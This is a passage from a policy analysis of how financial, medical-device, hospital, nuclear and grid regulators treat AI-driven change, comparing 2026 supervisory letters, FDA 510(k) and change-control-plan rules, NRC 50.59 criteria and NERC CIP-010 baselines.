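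In Australia, APRA called on 30 April for a "step-change" in how banks, insurers and pension funds manage AI risks. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which licenses financial firms and polices their conduct, sent an open letter on 8 May. Regulation Tomorrow's *ASIC urges immediate cyber resilience measures amid rising AI-driven threats* (2026) reports that ASIC urged firms to reassess their cyber plans as a first step and wanted them to treat cyber resilience as a core licensing obligation. ASIC's *Open letter to AFS licensees and market participants* also asked each firm's leadership to table the letter and discuss it. The minutes of that meeting will provide a useful record of when the firm considered the new threat and what it decided.

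ASIC had recently shown that it would enforce the duties underlying the letter. The lawyers Steenkamp, Newcomb and colleagues (2026) report in *The clock is at a minute to midnight* that the letter came within a fortnight of a A$2.5 million enforcement outcome against FIIG Securities. ASIC had pursued FIIG for cyber security failures under the firm's general licence obligations, much as the FCA had pursued TSB under its general principles.

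The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises banks, was a little firmer. In a circular of 29 May, the HKMA (2026) wrote that banks "are expected to" critically review whether their existing cyber defences are sufficient, in line with its existing supervisory requirements. (In the circular, "AIs" means authorized institutions, in other words the banks.) Hong Kong's securities regulator also issued a circular. Gibson Dunn's *Hong Kong Regulators Call for Strengthened Cyber Resilience Against AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* compares the two in a table for clients, and its column headings call the contents of both "requirements".

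The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, went furthest. On 7 July the chair of its Supervisory Board, Claudia Buch, called on those banks' chief executives to assess the impact of the changed threat "without delay" (Buch, 2026, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*). Each bank had until 31 October to send its supervisors an action plan with concrete measures, resources, responsibilities and timelines. Its supervisory team would discuss the plan and monitor progress, and the ECB would compare the plans across banks. Buch also asked banks to deal promptly with unresolved weaknesses that supervisors had found earlier, because these could become more serious as attackers improved. Any good reasons a bank had in 2024 for giving such a weakness low priority may no longer hold.

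Buch wrote that the plan was "in line with" DORA but cited no particular article. Under Article 6(5), a supervisor's instruction triggers a framework review, but a letter that "calls on" and "expects" may or may not count as an instruction. The law firm A&O Shearman's *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* described the letter as a "material escalation" of supervisory expectations. Few banks are likely to spend the summer disputing whether it is an instruction, because their own supervisors are waiting for the plan.

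The ECB also gave banks some relief. It postponed its yearly questionnaire on IT risk from September 2026 to February 2027 and offered to consider adjusting inspections case by case. In its May letter, *Frontier AI* (2026), AFME, the lobby group for Europe's wholesale banks, had welcomed the ECB's offer to consider short-term relief so that firms could put urgent repairs ahead of routine compliance work. Reassessment takes up the time of people who would otherwise be patching, and the ECB seems to have acknowledged this more concretely than other regulators.

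### The American exclusion

On 17 April, ten days after Anthropic's announcement, the three federal agencies that supervise American banks replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk that a bank makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or because staff misuse it. The new guidance covers quantitative methods that turn data into estimates, such as credit scores, but not generative or agentic AI. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin in which the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency announced the change, attributes the exclusion to these models being "novel and rapidly evolving".

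Lawmakers usually cite novelty and rapid change as reasons to write rules that name no technology, but the agencies cited them as reasons to exclude generative AI by name. One defence of the exclusion is that the guidance tells banks to validate a model partly by comparing its estimates with what later happened, and a system that drafts letters to customers produces no estimates to compare. Applying the test anyway might have produced a lot of paperwork and little safety. Still, the exclusion has an odd effect when a bank replaces a statistical credit model with a generative one. That change deserves a fresh assessment, but it also takes the system outside the guidance that explains how to do one.

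Despite the exclusion, generative and agentic tools remain subject to the risk management expectations that apply to banks in general, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The agencies also plan to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026), Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues that examiners already have some tools to make sure these systems operate safely.

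The agencies also took nearly the opposite position from New York on the force of guidance. They stated that the model risk guidance sets no enforceable standards and that a bank will face no supervisory criticism for departing from it. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management*, supervisors will criticize a bank only when weak risk management is linked to unsafe or unsound practices or to a violation of law. A bank with a New York licence and a federal supervisor could therefore receive two pieces of guidance labelled non-binding, one that it may safely ignore and another that might be cited in a settlement.

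### Testing the claim of convergence

In September 2026 the Financial Stability Institute, which the Bank for International Settlements runs to support financial supervisors, published a comparison of these responses. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026) covered authorities in Australia, Canada, the EU, Germany, Hong Kong, Japan, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Britain and the United States. It found that they were converging on reinforcing existing rules on cyber risk and operational resilience, and asking firms to carry them out faster, rather than writing new cyber rules for AI. On this account, the defences stay largely the same, with prompt patching, tight access controls and tested recovery plans.

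This is right as a description of rulebooks, since every letter described above rests on a rule or guideline that existed before April 2026. It is less convincing as evidence that the existing rules are enough, because the comparison records what authorities had announced, in most cases only a few months earlier. Crisanto and colleagues also report figures from the telecoms company Verizon which suggest that firms were bad at basic security before the pace increased. Organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of critical vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The figures cover organisations of all kinds and banks may do better, but they make it doubtful that asking firms to do the same things faster will be enough. The paper also allows for some "targeted additions" where firms use autonomous AI, such as logs of what an agent does, human approval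 for its most consequential actions and a reliable way to stop it.

The responses also differ greatly in force, despite agreeing on content. The paper's table lists the ECB's letter, which sets a deadline, alongside a Japanese minister's press conference and, for the US, a speech and congressional testimony by Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision. The main responses look less uniform when sorted by what a firm has to do.

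| Authority and date (2026) | What it asked firms to reassess | Wording | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies, 17 April | Nothing; generative and agentic AI are out of scope | No criticism for non-compliance | General duty to operate safely and soundly |
| OSFI, April | Whether key controls still work fast enough | "Should consider" | Its guidelines on technology, resilience and suppliers |
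| ASIC, 8 May | Cyber plans | Urges | General licence obligations |
| UK authorities, 15 May | Nothing expressly; firms should act on AI cyber risk | "Should", with no new expectations | Operational resilience rules |
| NYDFS, 21 May | The risk assessment | Recommends | 23 NYCRR 500.9 |
| HKMA, 29 May | Whether cyber defences are sufficient | "Are expected to" | Existing supervisory requirements |
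| ECB, 7 July | The impact of the new threat, with a plan by 31 October | "Calls on" and "expects" | DORA |

None of these documents creates a new legal duty to reassess. New York's letter has the clearest binding clause behind it, because section 500.9 requires reassessment when triggered and NYDFS has now given frontier models as an example of what can trigger it. The ECB's letter would be the hardest to ignore in practice, because the ECB demands a document by a set date. The British statement and the Canadian bulletins are advice on how to meet firms' existing duties.

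The legal differences matter least for the biggest banks. A large euro-area bank has a permanent team of supervisors who can ask about anything in the letter at the next meeting, raise a finding if the answer is poor, and compare it with what other banks are doing. Such a bank would probably have produced the plan even if Buch had only suggested it. Something similar seems to be true in Hong Kong, since the law firm lists supervisory expectations under "requirements".

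They matter much more for firms that rarely see a supervisor. New York's guidance covers individuals as well as organisations, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and an insurance agent working alone may go years without a visit from an examiner. If that agent ignores a recommendation, probably nothing happens until there is a breach, when the letter becomes evidence. The German financial regulator BaFin has set up a division for short, targeted IT inspections, according to Crisanto and colleagues. It aims to respond more effectively to new developments and incidents, but because these inspections take far less time than a full review, they might also let BaFin visit more firms. Australia's experience suggests that letters alone are slow to work. In a joint release published by ASIC in August, ASIC and APRA were still warning firms that they must act on their awareness of frontier AI,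 and added a preparedness checklist for boards.

Even for a large bank, a specific request gives supervisors better evidence than a general one. By November 2026 the ECB could compare its banks' plans and see which lacked detail. The British authorities asked for no comparable document, so they would have to examine banks directly to find out.

### One release after another

A clause about material change suits an event with a date, such as a migration or a merger. Several of these regulators described frontier AI as an ongoing change instead. OSFI wrote that it "is not a discrete or time-limited event", and Buch called it a long-term shift that is not tied to any single tool. Data Protection Report made the same point about New York, predicting that the "heightened" environment will become normal as more models come out.

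Crisanto and colleagues' timeline shows how often new models can appear. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April and a version for security work on 7 May. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, and OpenAI began previewing GPT-5.6 on 26 June. A bank that treated each date as a material change would have had to start five reassessments in twelve weeks.

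A bank that dismissed every new model as immaterial could also go wrong. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that the length of cyber task frontier models can reliably complete has recently been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, task length would grow by about 27% in the 50 days between OpenAI's May and June releases, which a risk committee could reasonably call incremental, but almost sixfold in a year. (Task length is only a rough stand-in for the danger to any particular bank, and progress comes in jumps, but any steady growth compounds in the same way.) The firm should therefore compare each new model with the assumptions in its last full assessment, not with the previous month's model. Section 500.9 does not specify which comparison to make, and a firm that compares each model only with the one before could go from one annual review to the next without finding a material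 change.

General release is no better a test of material change. In its May letter, NYDFS described the new capabilities as not yet broadly available and urged firms to prepare, but GPT-5.5, a comparable model, had already been public for four weeks, although with safeguards against misuse.

### Second thoughts in Britain

In April Sarah Breeden assured Parliament that existing regulation was flexible and that the Bank of England would not hesitate to act when justified. She sounded less sure on 30 June in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech at the ECB's annual forum in Portugal, where she told central bankers that "we must keep asking" whether technology-agnostic frameworks remain sufficient. She said the Bank's frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that it was unrealistic to expect a human to approve everything an agent does.

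Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, described this as a signal that finance needs bespoke AI regulation and a potential shift after years of insistence that existing frameworks were enough. That goes somewhat further than the speech. Breeden said that more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks "may be needed", and her doubt concerned agents that trade in markets or make payments for customers. On cyber attacks, the subject of the spring letters, she mostly wanted stronger versions of what banks already do. For example, she asked whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions during an outage, as Ukrainian banks have arranged.

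The distinction is sensible. When attackers improve, a bank that reassesses its risks knows roughly what to do next because the defences are familiar. When a bank lets an AI agent make payments, it knows about the change because it made it. But reassessment cannot resolve the problems that follow, because the rules do not yet settle how a customer consents to a whole series of purchases or who pays when the agent buys the wrong thing.

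FCA chief executive Nikhil Rathi (2026) was just as doubtful about the current approach in his speech *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, given six days before Breeden's, but he drew a different lesson. He said that "legislation will never keep up" and that traditional rule-making would no longer work in some areas. He wanted the FCA to collaborate more with firms and to act before the law catches up, as it had with buy-now-pay-later lending, which took about six years to come under its powers.

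The trade publication MLex reported the two officials' remarks on 1 July as a change of tone. *UK financial regulators’ tone shifts on AI after frontier models access shock* (Figueiredo, 2026) linked the change to a US export block in June that had cut off foreign users from Anthropic's newest models. The timing fits, but neither speech mentions the block, and Breeden's argument about agents does not depend on it.

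So far regulators have changed their tone but not their rules. The Mills Review of AI in retail financial services, published in July, proposed no AI rulebook and found the existing framework broadly fit for purpose for now, according to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026). The FCA is due to publish a guide to good and poor practice instead. New rules are most likely in payments, where the Treasury intends to consult on how regulation should adapt to AI agents that make payments.

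## Deciding whether a change to an AI product needs a new review: health

Medical device makers usually face a simpler question than banks did in 2026. Banks had to decide whether a change made by someone else required them to act, whereas device makers change their own products, often several times a year, after a regulator has reviewed them. In 1997, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first published guidance on when such a change needs a new review, and its practice is now more detailed than anything in finance.

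Most devices reach the American market through a premarket notification, known as a 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. More than 90% of clearances for AI-enabled devices take this route, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026). A new type of lower-risk device with no equivalent on sale can go through a route called De Novo, and the riskiest devices need full premarket approval. A maker cannot amend an existing 510(k), according to the FDA's website. If a change goes beyond what the clearance covers, the maker has to file a new one.

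### The American test for a modified device

21 CFR 807.81(a)(3) requires a new 510(k) when a maker is about to make a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or a major change in its intended use. Like New York's clause, the requirement depends on the effect of a change rather than its size, and the firm makes the first decision. The two rules differ most on the last of the five questions for reading a clause, which is what must follow the change. Under New York's clause, a bank updates its own assessment and keeps operating, whereas a device maker may not sell the changed device until the FDA clears it.

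The phrase "could significantly affect" is open to interpretation, so the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) gives the maker four questions to answer in order.

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device? If so, the maker probably doesn't need a new 510(k).
2. Does it only return the device to the specification that the FDA last cleared? Again, probably no new 510(k).
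3. Does it create or alter a risk of significant harm that the cleared device doesn't already control, or require a new or altered safeguard against such harm? If so, the maker probably needs a new 510(k).
4. Could it significantly affect the clinical functions or performance on which the intended use depends? If so, the maker probably needs one.

Significant harm here means an injury that needs professional medical care, a permanent impairment or death. One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a surgical robot that halts if readings from its two sets of position sensors differ by more than a fixed limit. The maker raises the limit to reduce false alarms and concludes from its own analysis that the new setting is safe. The maker still needs a new 510(k), because it has altered a safeguard against significant harm.

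The word "could" makes the test strict. If a maker finds that a change could significantly affect safety, successful testing does not cancel that finding, although an unexpected test result can overturn a decision not to file. The test also covers improvements. If a maker retrains a tumour detector to find noticeably more tumours, the maker intends to affect the device's effectiveness, and the FDA considers that intention enough to make a new 510(k) likely.

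The FDA also specifies what to compare a new version with, which New York's section 500.9 does not. The maker must compare each change with the device as last cleared, not with the previous version, and file for a new review when small changes add up to a significant one.

If the maker decides that no new 510(k) is needed, it documents its reasoning and keeps the file, which an FDA investigator can ask to see. None of the four financial clauses expressly requires such a record. However, the record only helps if somebody looks at it, and a wrong decision not to file may go unnoticed until an inspection or an injury.

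### Approving changes in advance

The test for whether a change needs a new review suits devices that change occasionally, but it works badly for machine learning products, which makers normally improve by retraining them on more data. Almost every worthwhile retraining is meant to change the product's performance. A maker that retrained every quarter could still be waiting for one clearance when the next version was ready.

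The FDA proposed a way around this in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker lists the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the maker can then make those changes without filing again. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, changes that a provider planned at its first assessment do not count as a "substantial modification".

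The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) lists what a plan contains. A plan describes the modifications, sets out a protocol for making them, and assesses their benefits and risks, individually and together. The protocol covers the data the maker will use and how it will retrain the model, measure the result, release the update and tell users. The changes should be few, specific and testable, and must keep the device within its intended use.

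In a hypothetical example from the FDA, software reads chest X-rays and flags feeding tubes that may be in the wrong place. The maker's plan for changes allows it to raise the software's sensitivity (the share of misplaced tubes it catches) and extend it to new X-ray machines. Using the same images, the maker also trains the software to spot a collapsed lung, which it does just as accurately. The maker needs a new submission for this feature because it was not in the plan. Selling a device that departs from its plan would generally break federal law, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction.

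### One plan, step by step

Fibresolve, an imaging algorithm made by the Californian company Imvaria, has been through this process. It analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause, before resorting to invasive tests such as a surgical biopsy. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024 through the De Novo route.

Imvaria had to get the plan approved first, so on 30 June 2025 it filed a 510(k) for essentially the same device with the plan attached. The FDA cleared it on 7 November, according to the agency's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database. The plan allows Imvaria to update the algorithm that analyses the scans. Under the clearance letter, which the consultancy Innolitics has published, Imvaria must file again if it departs from the plan in a way that makes a major change to the intended use or could significantly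 affect safety or effectiveness, so the old test still applies to changes outside the plan.

Imvaria then developed a second version of its software, which adds another model to the original (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026, *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*). The new model uses the scan along with the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (how much air they can breathe out after a full breath). If any of those three is missing, the software falls back on the first version. The FDA's guidance mentions adding inputs such as age as a change that may suit a plan.

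The new version then had to pass a test with criteria fixed beforehand. It had to meet the original device's targets of a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly clears) above 80%. It also had to be "non-inferior" to the first version, meaning that the statistical uncertainty around any difference had to exclude a loss of ten percentage points or more.

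Imvaria ran the old and updated versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%, so the update detected the disease in three more patients and raised three fewer false alarms. The 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1, so the update passed easily, but Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues report that the improvement was not statistically significant.

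The update passed, so Imvaria still had to document the change, update the labelling, tell users and monitor the results, but it did not need to make a new submission to the FDA. If the update had failed, Imvaria would have had to record the failure and keep the old version, unless it traced the failure to something unrelated to the plan.

This process is much better defined than "reassess after a material change", but passing it doesn't prove that an update is as good as the earlier version. A ten-point fall in sensitivity would mean missing about eight more of the 83 patients, so the margin allows an update to be somewhat worse. Several such losses could add up if Imvaria compared each version only with the one before, which is why the FDA recommends testing against both the original device and the latest version. Imvaria also reused the patients from its original study, and each reuse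 of a test set increases the risk of choosing versions that happen to suit those patients. Imvaria's chief executive co-wrote the paper, and the model's full design is proprietary.

Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues write that the FDA authorised the plan as part of the original marketing authorisation, but the FDA's record dates the plan to November 2025. The database has a field showing whether a device has an authorised plan, so a hospital buying such software can check a supplier's claim in a minute or two.

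### When the model belongs to someone else

Imvaria could follow its plan because it controlled the model. Suppose another company sells software that drafts radiology reports using a general-purpose model rented from a large AI developer. The developer then replaces the model with a newer one.

Almost every part of the plan is now hard to carry out. The company could not have described the change in advance, because it didn't know what the developer would do. It cannot show that its test images are separate from the training data, because it has never seen the training data. The plan requires it to test before release, but the new model was in hospitals before anyone could test it. Changing a general-purpose model may also alter behaviour that nobody thought to measure, such as how the software handles a scan with two unrelated problems.

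Section 807.81 applies to a device that is "about to be" changed, which assumes the maker knows a change is coming. If the new model could significantly affect safety, the company is selling a modified device without clearance, even though it neither made the change nor heard about it. The FDA would hold the company responsible, since the company has a device clearance and the AI developer does not. The FDA wrote in 2017 that makers "should know which versions of off-the-shelf software" their devices contain, but a maker using a rented model may be unable to find this out.

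Contracts can solve some of this. The company can pay for access to a fixed version, require notice before that version changes, test the replacement beside the old model, and switch only if the replacement passes. This is close to Imvaria's process, with the developer's new version treated as a proposed update. It works only while the developer keeps the old version running. If the developer sets a date to retire that version, the company has to finish its tests by then or withdraw the product.

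It is less clear whether the FDA would approve a plan that allowed any future version of a named model that passed the maker's tests. The best argument for such a plan is that the FDA accepts that more comprehensive testing can support a broader set of changes. But the FDA also wants modifications to be specific, and it warned in the 2017 guidance that a complete rewrite of a core algorithm may need a new 510(k) even if the performance claims stay the same. Replacing one general-purpose model with another looks more like a rewrite than a retraining, so a maker would be wise to ask the FDA before relying on such a plan.

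### Devices that get worse without changing

The American test also misses changes outside the product. If a hospital buys new scanners or begins treating an older population, an unchanged algorithm may become less accurate because its inputs no longer resemble its training data. Engineers call this data drift. Because the maker has changed nothing, section 807.81 does not require it to file anything.

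The FDA relies on monitoring after release. Fibresolve was tested on scans of 300 patients taken between 2005 and 2018, and in its *De Novo Summary (DEN220040)* the FDA noted that the results might not hold for more modern equipment. It made collecting data after release a condition of authorisation. *From Bench to Bedside*, an article on governing AI in health care, describes draft guidance the FDA published in 2025 on plans for detecting drift in AI-enabled devices.

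### What the evidence shows

In 2024, the last full year that researchers have counted, only 28 (16.7%) of the 168 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised had a predetermined change control plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology. The FDA only finalised its guidance on these plans in December of that year, so the share may well have grown since. Some makers may have no plan because they don't intend to change their devices. But any significant update to the other 140 devices needs a full submission, which gives their makers a reason to postpone improvements or to decide that a change isn't significant.

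The case for a pre-approved change also depends on the evidence for the original device, which is often thin. Li and colleagues used a language model to read the FDA's public summaries of nearly all the 1,247 AI-enabled devices authorised by July 2025. Only 54% mentioned any clinical validation study, and about 10% described a prospective one, in which researchers collect new cases instead of looking back at old ones. The share reporting tests at more than one site rose over time from 20% to over half. These figures are approximate because the model agreed with human readers on clinical validation about 81% of the time. Makers may also have done studies that the summaries leave out. Still, a hospital that cannot tell from the public record how well the first version worked on patients will struggle to judge whether the second is better.

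Recalls suggest that problems with AI medical devices often appear early. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 devices and found that 60 of them (about 6%) accounted for 182 recall events. Around 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most involved devices with no reported clinical validation. The lack of validation may not have caused the recalls, because a device can fail for reasons unrelated to its AI. Still, the findings suggest that the first year after release is a bad time for a maker to rely on its original assessment.

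Reports of harm are a weaker guide, partly because makers classify their own reports. Li and colleagues had their language model reclassify 1,841 reports about AI-enabled devices, and its classification of the type of event differed from the maker's in 119 of them. In one case the maker had recorded an injury, but the report described a stroke patient who died during an MRI scan. All four human reviewers agreed it should have been recorded as a death.

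### A hospital's duty to re-evaluate

Device law binds the company that makes the software, but the hospital that uses it must separately protect patients' electronic records under the Security Rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). The rule covers most American health care providers, health insurers and the contractors who handle records for them. Besides analysing their risks, these organisations must evaluate their security periodically and "in response to environmental or operational changes" that affect the security of the records (45 CFR 164.308(a)(8)).

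This 2003 wording covers external change more naturally than New York's "business or technology". "Operational" already covers changes within a hospital, so "environmental" probably refers to changes in the world around it. On this reading, Claude Mythos Preview was an environmental change because it made hospital networks easier to break into, and each hospital should have checked whether its safeguards were still adequate.

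This reading is uncertain because "environment" can also mean the hospital's own buildings and computer systems. The Department of Health and Human Services' 2010 guidance on risk analysis gives mostly internal examples, such as a change of ownership, turnover of key staff and plans for new technology. The rule also sets no deadline, so a hospital that re-evaluated in October 2026 could say it had responded to the events of April.

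The department proposed a much more precise rule in January 2025. Organisations would have to update their risk analysis at least once a year and whenever a change in their environment or operations might affect patients' records. In a related clause on technology inventories, the department listed "newly recognized threats" as an example of such a change, which would largely settle the argument about what "environment" means. Organisations would also generally have to patch critical flaws within 15 days.

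The proposal would also require organisations to do the separate evaluation before they make a change. That is sensible for a new records system, but an organisation can't evaluate an attacker's new tool before it appears, so the yearly risk analysis and its trigger would have to cover outside threats. Hospital and health IT groups objected to the cost and asked the Trump administration to withdraw the proposal. Until a final rule takes effect, organisations have to comply with the 2003 wording.

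### Chatbots outside device law

The FDA's rules on changes apply only to medical devices. Under the statute, software is a device if it is "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease" or in its treatment or prevention, among other things. This depends mainly on what the maker claims for the product, not on how people use it. A company that sells a chatbot for writing, coding and general questions does not usually become a device maker just because its customers ask about chest pains.

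If a start-up puts the same model into an app and advertises it as a way to diagnose heart disease, the app is very probably a medical device. The start-up then needs authorisation, has to compare each significant change with the authorised version, and faces the supplier problem described above. The company behind the general chatbot can replace the model overnight. It has no authorised version to compare the new one with, and no duty under device law to check whether the chatbot's advice on chest pain has got worse.

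Deciding whether a change needs a new review has become harder as chatbots have moved closer to medicine. In January 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records and ask questions about them, and said it was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. HIPAA generally doesn't cover such a service, because it binds hospitals, insurers and their contractors, not a company to which people choose to give their own records.

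American regulators have focused on products that claim a medical purpose. In November 2025 an FDA advisory committee discussed mental health devices that use generative AI, none of which the agency had authorised at the time. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on wellness products and software that supports clinical decisions, generally reducing the number of these products it oversees. It did not bring general chatbots under its rules on device changes.

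Britain takes a similar approach. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) said in 2023 that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it, but that one adapted or directed towards medical uses probably is. Under the agency's February 2025 guidance, whether a digital mental health product is a medical device also depends on its intended purpose and what the software does. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care, so the British approach may change.

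## Screening changes against fixed tests: energy

Device makers must still judge what "significantly" means when they answer the FDA's four questions. American energy regulators leave less to judgement. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires the owner of a nuclear plant to compare each change with eight criteria, and the standards for the power grid set deadlines in days. Neither set of rules mentions AI.

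### Eight criteria for a nuclear plant

A nuclear plant's licence rests on a final safety analysis report, in which the owner describes the plant, the accidents that could happen there, and the equipment and procedures that would contain them. If every departure from that report needed approval, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would be flooded with requests for minor changes, such as replacing one pump with another. 10 CFR 50.59 therefore lets an owner change the plant or its procedures without approval if the change leaves the licence's technical specifications intact and meets none of the rule's eight criteria. Otherwise, the owner must first get a licence amendment.

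Under the current text of eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, an alteration counts as a "change" only if it affects a design function (roughly, a job that the safety report relies on), the way the plant performs or controls that function, or an analysis showing that the function will be carried out.

The criteria date from 1999. Before then, an owner needed approval for any change that raised an "unreviewed safety question", and even a tiny increase in the chance of an accident could raise one. The NRC (1999) rewrote the section to allow increases without approval if they are not "more than minimal".

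### An AI assistant in the control room

Nuclear plants have begun to use AI assistants. In August 2026 the Californian company Atomic Canyon launched NIVA, which it developed with industry bodies, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026). By October most of the 94 US reactors had accepted an offer to bring AI into their operations, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026).

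Suppose a plant puts an AI assistant in its control room to search the manuals and suggest the likely cause of an alarm. Staff read the suggestion and then follow the approved procedure as before. Because the assistant isn't connected to any equipment, the owner will probably conclude that it affects no design function and not apply the eight criteria.

That conclusion could be wrong, because the regulation's definition of procedures includes "assumed operator actions and response times". Suppose the safety report assumes that staff will isolate a leak within 30 minutes. If the owner rewrites the procedure so that staff must consult the assistant first, and this takes five minutes, the owner has altered how the plant performs a function that the report relies on. The owner must then assess the change against the criteria, even though the assistant only gives advice. But if staff get into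 the habit of asking the assistant first, they may lose the same five minutes without anyone having changed a document.

A year later the owner wants the assistant to adjust the valves that feed water to the steam generators, a job that simpler automatic controls do now. The change would affect how the plant controls a function, so the owner has to answer all eight questions.

| The owner needs an amendment if the change would... | What to ask about the connected assistant |
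|---|---|
| make an accident in the safety report more than minimally more frequent | Could its bad commands cut off the water more often than today's controls do? |
| make safety equipment more than minimally more likely to malfunction | Would false starts wear out the backup pumps? |
| make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse | After a steam pipe breaks, could it keep feeding the damaged side? |
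| make the consequences of a malfunction more than minimally worse | If a valve sticks, could it delay staff who are trying to take over? |
| create the possibility of a new type of accident | Could it move several systems together in a way nobody has analysed? |
| create the possibility of a malfunction with a new result | Could one software error affect every steam generator at once? |
| exceed or alter a limit that protects a barrier against radioactive release | Could sudden overcooling push the fuel or the cooling system past its limit? |
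| depart from a calculation method used in the safety report | Does the owner also use AI to redo the safety calculations? |

The last question is easy here, since the assistant does no safety calculations. The first is much harder because the regulation gives no number for "minimal", and the owner has to estimate how often the assistant would send a bad command. Engineers have decades of failure records for pumps and valves but very few records for a language model that controls equipment. An owner that can't support its estimate can't show that the increase is minimal, so it would probably have to apply for an amendment.

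The question about one software error is just as difficult. Engineers protect a plant by installing several copies of important equipment, assuming the copies won't all fail together. But if every copy runs the same software, one error can make them all fail at once, which engineers call a common cause failure.

An NRC official told the agency's safety advisers in late 2024 that its regulations were flexible enough to adapt to AI, but warned that proving a system's explainability would be harder, according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025). The agency's detailed guides have more gaps than its regulations. A review described in Nuclear Engineering International suggested that AI systems may need extra tests before they enter operation, and thorough cyber security tests even if they have no safety role.

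### What the NRC sees afterwards

An owner that makes a change without approval must write down why the change met none of the criteria. At least every 24 months, it must also send the NRC a summary of each evaluation, so the NRC learns about decisions not to ask for approval. The FDA has to find such decisions by inspecting a maker's files. But the owner that classed its advice-only assistant as no change has no evaluation to send.

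A nuclear plant owner compares each change with the safety report "as updated", which includes earlier changes made without approval, whereas a device maker compares each version with the one last cleared. If an owner treated a 5% increase in accident frequency as minimal, ten such changes would raise the frequency by 63%. The NRC could notice the trend in the owner's reports, but the eight criteria do not prevent this cumulative increase.

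In July 2026 the NRC proposed letting owners show that an increase is minimal by using a probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates how often combinations of failures would damage the reactor core or release radiation. POWER Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that this would supplement the existing analysis, not replace it. Owners could also adopt some new calculation methods without separate approval if the NRC had approved their process for validating them. For the AI assistant, a risk assessment would still need the missing failure rate.

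Comments closed on 31 August (Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*, 2026), and a Nuclear Innovation Alliance timetable (2026) put the final rule at 29 December. Until a final rule takes effect, owners must use the existing test.

The NRC is also revising its guidance on digital equipment. In November it proposed removing wording that "gave a mistaken impression" that owners could not use section 50.59 to digitise the systems that shut down a reactor and start its emergency equipment, according to Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026). The guidance endorses a 2001 industry report, which the NRC evaluated against a 1997 review plan. Owners would still have to apply the eight criteria to any AI they put into these systems.

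Section 50.59 covers only what an owner does to its own plant, so it did not require any owner to review its safety report when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. A separate regulation, 10 CFR 73.54, requires each plant to protect its computers and have a cyber security plan.

### Baselines for the power grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them, which makes them binding in the United States, and regional bodies audit the utilities. NERC's cyber security standards, which have the prefix CIP (critical infrastructure protection), exempt nuclear plant systems that the NRC covers.

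CIP-010 deals with changes to the computers that run the grid. A utility must record a baseline for its more important systems, listing the operating system or firmware, the installed software and its version, the open network ports and the security patches. Before making a change that departs from the baseline, the utility must authorise it and work out which security controls it could affect. Afterwards it must check that those controls still work. Any departure from the baseline triggers this review, so staff do not have to decide whether a change is material. For its most critical systems, the utility must also test the change first and look for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days.

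This works well for software that a utility installs itself, but badly when a supplier hosts the AI model, because an update can change how a tool behaves without changing the baseline, as Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* points out. Suppose a supplier overnight replaces the model behind a program that summarises alarms for a control centre. The program's version number, ports and patches stay the same, so the utility's check detects no change, even if the new model leaves out alarms that the old one included.

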